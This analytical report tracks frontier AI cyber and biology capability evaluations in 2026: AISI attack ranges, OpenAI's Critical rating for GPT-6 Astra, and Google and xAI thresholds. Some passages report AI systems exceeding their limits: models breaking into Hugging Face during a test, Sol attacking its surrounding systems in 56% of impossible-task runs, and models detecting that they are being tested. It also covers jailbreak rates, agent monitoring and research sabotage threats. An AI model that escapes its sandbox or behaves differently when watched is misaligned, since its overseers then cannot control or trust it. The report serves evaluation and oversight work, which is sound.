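Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and Opus 4.6 had the next-best average. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's May result for the later version, which also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower. It got stuck on the network's ordinary computer systems, so AISI could not tell how good it was at attacking industrial equipment.

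Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. If two models were equally good, chance would still put a given model ahead by three finishes to none about one time in ten, and by six to three nearly one time in five. The average number of steps is more informative than the number of finishes because it also includes failed attempts.

The simulated networks are also easier targets than most real ones because they have no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. However, the model's results were still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker willing to spend more on tokens might do better.

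### Cyber time horizons

AISI also tracks progress with time horizons. Its researchers estimate how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, then calculate the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds on 80% of tasks that take an expert an hour. Because the scale is human time, AISI can compare weak and strong models even as it adds harder tasks.

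The institute has raised its estimate of how fast the time horizon is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

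The two rates soon lead to very different forecasts. A one-hour horizon that doubles every eight months grows to about 2.8 hours after one year and 8 hours after two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows to about 5.9 hours after one year and 34 hours after two.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" both trends. The institute said it was unclear whether this was a new, faster trend. CyberScoop reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had separately found both models ahead of the earlier pace.

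AISI described the February figure as an internal estimate, so it may have done little to prepare the public for April. Anyone who knew of it still had warning that progress had been speeding up before Mythos Preview, which then exceeded even the faster forecast.

The measure is imperfect evidence of a jump. AISI calls its set of tasks "narrow", and the token limit was a fortieth of the budget on the simulated networks. Models whose results keep improving with more tokens probably have longer time horizons than AISI measured. This would affect the newest models most, so the token limit more likely makes the gain look too small than too large.

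### A jump or a continuing trend

Anthropic security researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe Claude Mythos Preview's exploit development as a "step-change". They were most concerned that the model could both turn flaws into components of an attack and combine those components into a complete attack.

Its general abilities are harder to assess. Anthropic adapted an index from Epoch AI that combines scores from many tests into one number by estimating test difficulty and model ability on the same scale. It then divided the rate of improvement in recent models by the rate in earlier ones, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the trend had not changed. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models Anthropic chose as the start of the recent period.

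The range is wide partly because some of these recent periods contain very few models. If the period starts with the model just before Mythos Preview, the slope depends on two data points. Few tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so its score had large error bars. Anthropic used mostly internal tests and warned that its figures cannot be compared with Epoch's public index. The figures are evidence that general progress sped up, but weak evidence of how much.

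Counting only completed attacks can exaggerate a change in ability, as in the earlier example of a five-stage biological task. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of passing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and an attempt ends at the first failure. Its chance of finishing is *p*³², and it completes *p*(1 − *p*³²)/(1 − *p*) steps on average. An average of 16 steps implies that *p* is about 95.3%, and an average of 22 implies about 97.6%. The table adds two imaginary earlier models, each with a *p* 2.3 percentage points lower than the next model's.

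| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing | Chance of at least one finish in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.7% | 9 | 4% | 36% |
| 93.0% | 12 | 10% | 64% |
| 95.3% (fits Opus 4.6) | 16 | 21% | 91% |
| 97.6% (fits Mythos Preview) | 22 | 46% | Over 99% |

Each time the chance of passing a step rises by the same amount, the chance of finishing roughly doubles. Steady progress on single steps can therefore come with a sudden rise in completed attacks. This fits AISI's finding that Mythos Preview performed similarly to its rivals on easier isolated tasks but better on long ones.

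The calculation does not fit the results perfectly. It predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish about two attempts in ten, but Opus 4.6 finished none, which would happen only about 9% of the time at that rate. Mythos Preview also finished slightly less often than predicted. Some steps are probably much harder than others, in which case Mythos Preview may have finished because it had really improved at one or two things that Opus 4.6 could not do, rather than at every step.

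Compounding cannot explain the Firefox results so easily. Suppose an exploit takes ten equally hard steps. A success rate of about 1%, close to that of Opus 4.6, implies a 37% chance of failing at each step, while Mythos Preview's 72% implies a 3% chance. The failure rate per step would have fallen more than tenfold, whereas in The Last Ones it only halved. The drop is similar if the exploit takes 32 steps, from 13% to 1%. Part of the gain came from two unusually useful bugs, but Opus 4.6 had the same bugs available and could rarely exploit them.

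Exploit development appears to have jumped, while the ability to carry out long attacks may have improved at its earlier rate. By mid-May, AISI had found that GPT-5.5 was at a similar level to Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the institute saw this as part of a broader trend. Because two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, the jump is unlikely to have been an accident of Anthropic's training. Glasswing therefore gave defenders only a short head start over other models of this strength.

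Anthropic's later models improved more slowly. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploit development but "only modestly above" Mythos Preview. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded the cyber results of Mythos 5. This looks more like a single large step than a lasting increase in the pace of improvement, although later models' gains would also look small on tests that Mythos Preview had nearly saturated.

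## OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra, August to November 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra met the Critical threshold for cyber, the higher of the two levels in its framework. It had never placed a model at that level before. A model is Critical for cyber if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems;
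- it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone.

OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for cyber seven months before the September announcement. Less than eight weeks before the announcement, it judged that its best model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below Critical.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, covers three models, all of which OpenAI rated High for cyber. The tests for that level had become too easy for Sol, the strongest of the three. It solved 96.7% of a new set of capture-the-flag challenges, which OpenAI had chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them.

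OpenAI relied mainly on an internal test called VulnLMP to rule out a Critical rating for Sol. In the test, the model spends days searching widely used software, including browsers, for flaws and trying to turn them into attacks. OpenAI counted a crash only as a lead and wanted reproducible proof that an attacker could do harm with it. Sol found credible flaws in hardened software and sometimes gained limited control of the program. It got further with one flaw than GPT-5.5, which had only crashed the program. But Sol never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought it searched widely enough but lacked judgement about which flaws deserved a long effort and how to turn a crash into control.

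From this, readers could learn what Sol lacked, but not how close it was to Critical, because OpenAI reported no score for VulnLMP. In its preview post for the model, OpenAI also cautioned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It gave that uncertainty as one reason for releasing Sol in phases with stronger safeguards.

Among the outside testers, Irregular found Sol about equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, while AISI found a larger improvement. Sol finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company, in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. It never finished Doing Life, a network of similar difficulty with extra protection such as antivirus software on every machine, but it reached step 21 of 23 three times.

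OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders an opportunity "that may narrow as offensive capabilities improve". This statement was out of date within a month, as was a similar one that Anthropic had written about Claude Opus 4.6 in March, a month before it announced Mythos Preview.

### From a provisional finding to release

On 7 August, OpenAI said in a short post that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It based this conclusion on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments.

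OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection of the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and testing, so that staff could interrupt dangerous activity. It planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

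OpenAI was already tightening its controls for another reason. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a security test, and the company paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its infrastructure. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and on 28 August it restarted the large frontier run it had paused.

Four days later, OpenAI confirmed the designation, saying it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the threshold. It also said the new safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for a release. On 3 September, it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations.

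OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra but continued activities that met the stricter requirements. This was consistent with the letter of the framework, because OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and by the time it did, it considered the safeguards adequate. But if Astra already had Critical abilities on 6 August, OpenAI spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model while still building some of the protections.

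### The tests of Astra

OpenAI dropped three of its six cyber tests between Sol and Astra. It retired capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench, its tests for the High rating, because models had saturated them. It also retired VulnLMP, the basis for its judgement of Sol, in favour of newer benchmarks and assessments by its own experts.

The table compares the two models on the same versions of each test. The first three rows are OpenAI's own tests, though Sol's ExploitBench score comes from The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. The other rows come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

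| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser | 78.5% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench: working out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code, best of four runs | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: exploiting software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: attacking current real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
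| CyScenarioBench: simulated attacks with many stages, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection, average success | 51% | 52% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence because all the flaws in the test were already public, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of them in training. In one case, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one that it recalled. The test also gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, so it does not measure reliability.

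OpenAI therefore built a second version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended in April. Astra succeeded far more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. This is better evidence because Astra could not have memorised the answers. But the model still started from known flaws, while the Critical definition requires it to find its own.

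Sandbox Bench comes closer to that, because all but one of its flaws were zero-days. But OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs, since other layers of protection surround them.

**OpenAI's expert assessments.** The most direct evidence came from assessments in which OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack real, widely used software in a laboratory. Researchers who use AI to look for flaws normally steer it towards promising areas and away from dead ends. In these assessments, the specialists could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or influence the direction of the work. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, and it could search the web and run up to 64 copies of itself in parallel.

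Astra took 29 hours to break out of a hardened browser and run its own commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded against the official release after another 12 hours. In a second assessment, it took less than 12 hours to find flaws in a hardened operating system and gain full control from an ordinary user account.

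The request to adapt the attack was a kind of human intervention, but it corrected the experts' own mistake and gave Astra no technical help. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI reported no result for Sol in these assessments, so some of Astra's advantage over Sol may come from a better way of running the test. That can't explain the whole advantage, because Sol failed to produce a complete attack even with people supervising and redirecting its work on VulnLMP, and Astra was well ahead on tests that both models took.

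Irregular's FrontierCyber tests give a model a security goal on real software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route to the goal. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of this round's seven Elite challenges, the hardest group. Astra found zero-days in a database system, a mobile device and a browser engine, though Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

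Irregular's figure for Sol was 19 of 197, or about 10%, in July and 15% in September. The set of challenges had changed, so comparing Astra's 38% with the July figure would overstate the improvement.

### Which part of the definition Astra met

OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra met, but its plain-language explanation closely follows the first. That explanation, which OpenAI repeated in its *Safety overview* (2026) on the day of the release, describes a model that can, "with the right tools and access", discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each stage.

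Most of the published evidence concerns that condition. The browser and operating-system assessments show that Astra could find zero-days in hardened software and build complete attacks from them without technical guidance. They do not show how many such systems it could break. The definition requires "many", and OpenAI described two hardened targets in detail. The ten successes on Sandbox Bench and the zero-days that Irregular found add to the number of vulnerable programs, but Irregular's results add no fully hardened ones.

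OpenAI's and Irregular's findings may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI let Astra work for up to 41 hours on the browser, with web access and many copies running at once, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. The two may also have set different standards for a "fully hardened" target. Outsiders could not resolve this in September, because OpenAI withheld the names and attack details until the products' makers had time to fix the flaws. The outside evidence therefore supported a large increase in ability but did not confirm that Astra met the first condition.

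The September evidence was thinner for the second condition, which concerns carrying out a whole attack. Astra completed nine of ten CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, but these were simulations. It was no better than Sol at evading detection, which matters if a hardened target has people watching for intruders. OpenAI needed only one condition for the rating, so the thinner evidence did not affect the decision.

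The first condition also leaves OpenAI room for judgement, because "many" and "hardened" have no numerical meaning. OpenAI chose the cautious reading. A strict reader could have asked for successes against more products before accepting the rating, but a model that can break the current version of a major browser in under two days is a severe danger whether or not it can do the same to ten others.

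### Safeguards and limited access

OpenAI said it had to guard against people using a model this capable to attack hardened systems, and against the model taking unauthorised actions of its own, including during development. Some safeguards had to be in place before release because of the second danger.

To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. The tests did not include the classifiers that OpenAI adds in its products. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore still depended on its classifiers and account monitoring to stop a persistent attacker.

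At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work. OpenAI planned to extend this to defenders through a form of access called Daybreak Blue. According to The Indian Express, the public version would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but would refuse to write exploits that prove a flaw is real. These limits were much stricter than those on default access to GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI's approach was closer to Anthropic's with Mythos Preview, except that OpenAI released the underlying model widely and relied on refusals to withhold the model's most dangerous skills.

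OpenAI also monitored Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, using a system that could stop a task automatically, and warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard or impossible security tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

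### GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November, eleven weeks after the first Critical designation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical for cyber and High for biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

OpenAI called the new models the most capable it had released for cyber tasks, but their test results were less clear than GPT-6 Astra's. Mowshowitz found the tests hard to interpret but thought GPT-6.2 Astra was moderately more capable than its predecessor. He reported that Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra and that AISI placed the new model at the frontier.

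Two weeks after the release, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a new simulated company network called Zero Energy. In AISI's earlier networks, the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. For Zero Energy, they reviewed the design for security and left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find its own. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

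| Model | Runs that broke into the network | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The figures come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%.

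A setup error weakens the result because it gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The test therefore shows what the models could do once partly inside a network, but not whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. Mathur also quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would have to get past the model's safeguards and avoid or outpace any security team watching the network.

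Even so, Zero Energy is the best public evidence that the Astra models meet the second Critical condition. They worked out a new route through a hardened network and followed it to the end. The setup error helped them at the start, but Sol did not complete the test in any attempt. According to Engadget, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the performance "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

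Irregular's findings are the main reason to doubt the rating. GPT-6 Astra had beaten none of Irregular's fully hardened targets, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed no overall gain. But the first condition for a Critical rating requires success against many well-protected systems, not all of them, so a model can meet it and still fail against the best-protected products. OpenAI's experts had already watched Astra break into two well-protected systems.

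OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so once a model gets that rating, the framework can't show whether later models are more dangerous. Mowshowitz suggested perhaps adding another level to test for. Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building, can't measure further increases in capability for long either. It separated both Astra models from Sol, but distinguished them from each other only by time and cost. Unless developers and AISI build harder tests, the public will learn little from the next Critical rating about how much more a model can do.

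GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at High for AI self-improvement, the category in its framework for models that could speed up AI research. GPT-6.2 Sol remained below High. In September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra below High, although that model solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. OpenAI's threat models for GPT-6.2 Astra include a model corrupting research that later safety decisions depend on.

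### Whether the crossing was foreseen

OpenAI gave the public almost no warning of the Critical rating, though it had issued four warnings before it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High. The six main points at the start of the GPT-5.6 card include no forecast of a Critical rating. The closest is the remark that the defenders' opportunity might narrow, which gives no threshold or date.

The lead time depends on which decision counts as the crossing. The first explicit warning came on 7 August, 25 days before the confirmed designation, but it was itself a provisional finding. This report has treated provisional designations as crossings for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, and by that standard the lead time was zero.

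OpenAI may also have been surprised. In its July card, it had reported that Sol judged poorly which flaws to pursue, and Astra's browser attack showed that a new model could overcome this weakness. OpenAI announced the change the day after reaching its conclusion, which it based on tests from the previous few days. However, it was already training Astra around the time it published the card, since its pause after the July intrusion covered some of that work. Its staff may therefore have seen signs of rapid improvement before the public could.

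People outside OpenAI had better reason to expect it to reach Critical during 2026. Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in every major browser and operating system in April, and AISI reported in May that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded the previous trend. Even so, outsiders would have had trouble predicting that the next model would reach Critical. In Irregular's July tests, GPT-5.5 solved about 5% of FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 10%. The same proportional rise from Sol's September score of 15% would have taken Astra to about 27%, but it reached 38%.

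AISI had tested these models for years, and it was also surprised when GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range. It had expected no model released in 2026 to do so. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as Engadget reports. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra almost three months before AISI published the result.

Astra's crossing of the Critical threshold was therefore foreseeable, but it came without advance notice and earlier than the published tests of OpenAI's own models suggested. OpenAI's July judgement about Sol still looks reasonable, because Sol failed to produce a complete attack when people looked hard for one, and later did badly on the same tests that Astra passed. But OpenAI published no intermediate measure, such as the number of hardened programs a model could partly control, that would have shown how quickly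 its models were approaching the threshold.

### Why OpenAI could confirm it within weeks

On cyber, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in less than a month. In biology, it has treated models as High since July 2025 without ever confirming the rating. The difference is mostly that cyber experts can give a model real software in a closed laboratory and see whether it takes control, while biological evaluators have to rely on proxies. The browser and operating-system attacks were direct examples of the ability that the threshold describes.

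Successes are also stronger evidence than failures in this kind of test. A model that fails may have lacked time or tools, or may have held back, but it can't fake a working exploit. OpenAI learned more from one success against a hardened browser than from Sol's repeated failures, although it needed further successes on other systems to support the word "many".

A developer can therefore use a provisional cyber finding as a short stage in which it protects the model while its experts try to settle the question. OpenAI did this, and most of its August precautions would have come too late if it had waited for the September evidence. Confirming the rating then disrupted its plans relatively little, because it had already paused the non-compliant work, built the safeguards and planned the restricted release. A developer that had done none of this would have had a strong commercial reason to keep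 the finding provisional, or to go on ruling Critical out.

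## Google's alert thresholds, and what xAI and Meta reported

Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models against alert thresholds, the early-warning scores it sets below its Critical Capability Levels. Since 2025, Google has reported Gemini models reaching the cyber alert threshold, and one model reached the biological threshold in August 2025. Google did not confirm that any of the models discussed below had reached a Critical Capability Level.

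### How an alert works

Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if they are substantially more capable. The alert threshold therefore has to be far enough below the capability level it warns about that a model scoring just under the threshold at one assessment won't reach the level before the next. If a test score rises by 4 points a month and full assessments are six months apart, the threshold has to be at least 24 points below the level. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the same threshold gives only three months' notice. Google DeepMind can respond by testing more often or lowering the threshold.

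When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company works with internal and outside experts to assess how close the model is to the level, then draws up a response plan. Most plans add safeguards. If the experts find that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead change the alert threshold.

The tests behind the alerts are easier than the dangerous tasks. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker presenting the tests said they were "definitely not at the threshold" where radical action would be justified, and that building tests that hard would take more work. A model can therefore trigger an alert when the company has no test that could show whether the model has reached the capability level.

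| Model | Cyber | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Alert reached, level not reached | Alert not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert reached, level not reached | Alert reached; Google could not rule out the level, but later judged it not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alert reached, level not reached | Alert not reached, under a revised framework |
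| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Google could not rule out that the model was "approaching" the level | The same, for biological information |

### Cyber: from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google then published a short model card and said it would release a fuller report once per model family. Fortune also reported that Kevin Bankson, an AI governance expert, wrote on X that one report per family might leave fine-tuned versions of a model without their own published results.

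Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. At the time, a model reached that level if it could cut the cost of a high-impact cyber attack at least tenfold. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, gives detailed results for a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning in parallel. In tests of four skills that attackers need (reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden), Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 challenges pitched at experienced professionals. In another set of tests, it solved all 13 medium challenges but only 3 of the 13 hardest. Google concluded that Deep Think was below Level 1 because it struggled with the tasks most like real attacks.

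In November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard skills challenges. It found an unintended shortcut in two of them, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both as intended. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives 6 of 12 as the earlier score for the Gemini 2.5 models, although Deep Think had scored 4 in August. The number of attempts may explain the difference. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and it allowed Deep Think 50 attempts at each hard challenge in August but up to 200 per challenge in November. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 39% chance of solving a challenge in 50 attempts and an 87% chance in 200.

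Google had expected the old challenges to become too easy, so it had already commissioned 13 harder ones. Each simulated a complete attack, in which the model might have to explore a network and exploit a flaw, then do both again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. If Google made at least ten attempts at each, as it did in its other cyber tests, the average success rate was probably below about 2%. That is good evidence that the model can't carry out whole attacks alone. But the level concerns help to attackers, and a model can help a skilled person a great deal without finishing an attack. Outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro faster than people at some well-defined tasks and weaker at hard ones.

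Google had also changed the level in September 2025, replacing the tenfold cost reduction with a test of whether a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest measures. Expected harm is closer to what the policy is meant to prevent, since a tenfold saving on an attack that nobody wants to carry out matters little. But outsiders could have used published evidence to argue about a tenfold saving, and they have no comparable figure for the new level.

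The next Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the capability level itself, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' policy documents.

### Biology: a provisional designation withdrawn

Google's assessment of Deep Think in August 2025 was its equivalent of Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 ten weeks earlier and OpenAI's on ChatGPT agent two weeks earlier. At the time, a model reached Google's CBRN level if it could significantly help someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. Deep Think scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on all the multiple-choice biology and chemistry tests that Google reported. It also gave more detailed answers to open-ended questions, but did not consistently get a user past every bottleneck.

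Google relied most on 15 experts, eight internal and seven external, who worked through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They found that the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Interim results from outside testers were more mixed, because the model's answers sometimes contained errors that only an expert would notice.

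Google said it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the level and that it needed to study the question further. By this report's definition, that was a provisional designation. Google released the model with filters on dangerous answers, usage limits, automated monitoring backed by human reviewers, and the ability to disable accounts. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before the launch. Google said its protection of the weights already met the standard the framework recommended for this level.

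Three months later, Google said that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met". This is the only provisional designation in this report that a developer has withdrawn. Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold, although it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on one set of laboratory questions and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test.

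Google changed its standard between the two decisions. The revised CBRN level, like the cyber one, was based on additional expected harm at severe scale, and Google called the new framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The expert exercise also changed. In November, the experts judged the model against a summary of what an attacker could find on the internet for each stage. They found minimal uplift, mostly in saved time. A stricter comparison could produce that result even if the model had become more useful.

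Google did cite new evidence in its favour, the preliminary results of a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum co-funded the trial, which tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The description matches the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose null result supports the judgement that the models of mid-2025 fell short of the level. The result is weaker evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was further from the level than Deep Think had been, as a reader would conclude from the two alert decisions alone.

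### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 as a model for coding, professional work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It first gave the model to trusted defenders in its Fairwind programme. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release, and wanted feedback on its safeguards before opening the model to more users.

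The safety findings followed in October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach on 13 October, and Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. In the executive summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google reported a "significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models. It could not rule out "the unmitigated model approaching" the cyber level or, for biological information, the CBRN level, and said it had added safeguards in response.

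"Approaching" leaves Google's position unclear. The November 2025 report had defined a category for doubtful cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and Deep Think would have belonged in it. Read literally, a model that "may be approaching" a level is further from it than a model in that category. The statement also adds little about cyber, since Gemini models had been at the alert threshold for a year and a half. But Google also described each level as a potential for significant uplift to attackers, and it responded with safeguards and restricted access. It therefore acted more as if it had made a provisional designation, although its wording was closer to a warning.

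Mowshowitz found the report frustrating because he often could not tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, always in ways that made Argon look better. Argon detected much more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which could lower its scores on dangerous tasks, though Mowshowitz saw evidence both ways. He did not think Argon was dangerous enough to raise an alarm.

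### Whether the alerts gave warning

Google had announced its cyber alert by 1 August 2025, at least three months before OpenAI first warned that its models were close to High for cyber. After the alert, Google tested more often and had harder challenges ready when the old ones became too easy.

The alert was less useful as a guide to timing. It is supposed to mean that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment, yet Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached the alert but not the level. When Google announced Argon, its models had been at that stage for 18 months, counting from the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that solved 4 hard challenges had the same official status as one that solved 11. A second alert closer to the level, such as completing a few of the 13 simulated attacks, would have shown the public whether models were approaching it.

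In biology the alert gave no lead time, though its purpose was to separate models getting close to the level from models that might already have reached it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the alert threshold. Google reported that Deep Think had, and said in the same document that it could not rule out that the model had reached the level itself. Deep Think may have been a large enough advance to cross the whole safety margin at once, or the margin may have been too narrow. Google's later withdrawal suggests a third possibility, that its doubts in August came more from weak tests than from the model being close to the level.

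### xAI and Meta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August 2025. The model was already on sale, and Google had included its scores in the Deep Think card 19 days earlier. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described tests of dangerous capabilities on a nearly final version before release. For Grok 4.20, in April 2026, xAI assessed CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks under its own framework, as it explained in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

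xAI's main explanation of how it prevents weapons misuse concerns what its models refuse to do. It wrote that it trains them to turn down requests that would lower the barriers to making CBRN or cyber weapons. Its 2025 framework set a limit of the same kind, under which a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. A company can check such a limit cheaply and often. But a model cannot cross it by becoming more capable, so a declaration like Anthropic's or OpenAI's has no natural place in the scheme.

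Grok 4's general test scores were in the range where OpenAI had begun to have doubts. In Google's comparison, it beat o3 on all four tests, scoring 25.4% against 20.3% on a set of very hard academic questions and 79.0% against 72.0% on programming. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI rated High in biology, was only slightly stronger than o3. General scores are weak evidence of biological capability, but these suggest that Grok 4 was not far below the models its rivals had designated.

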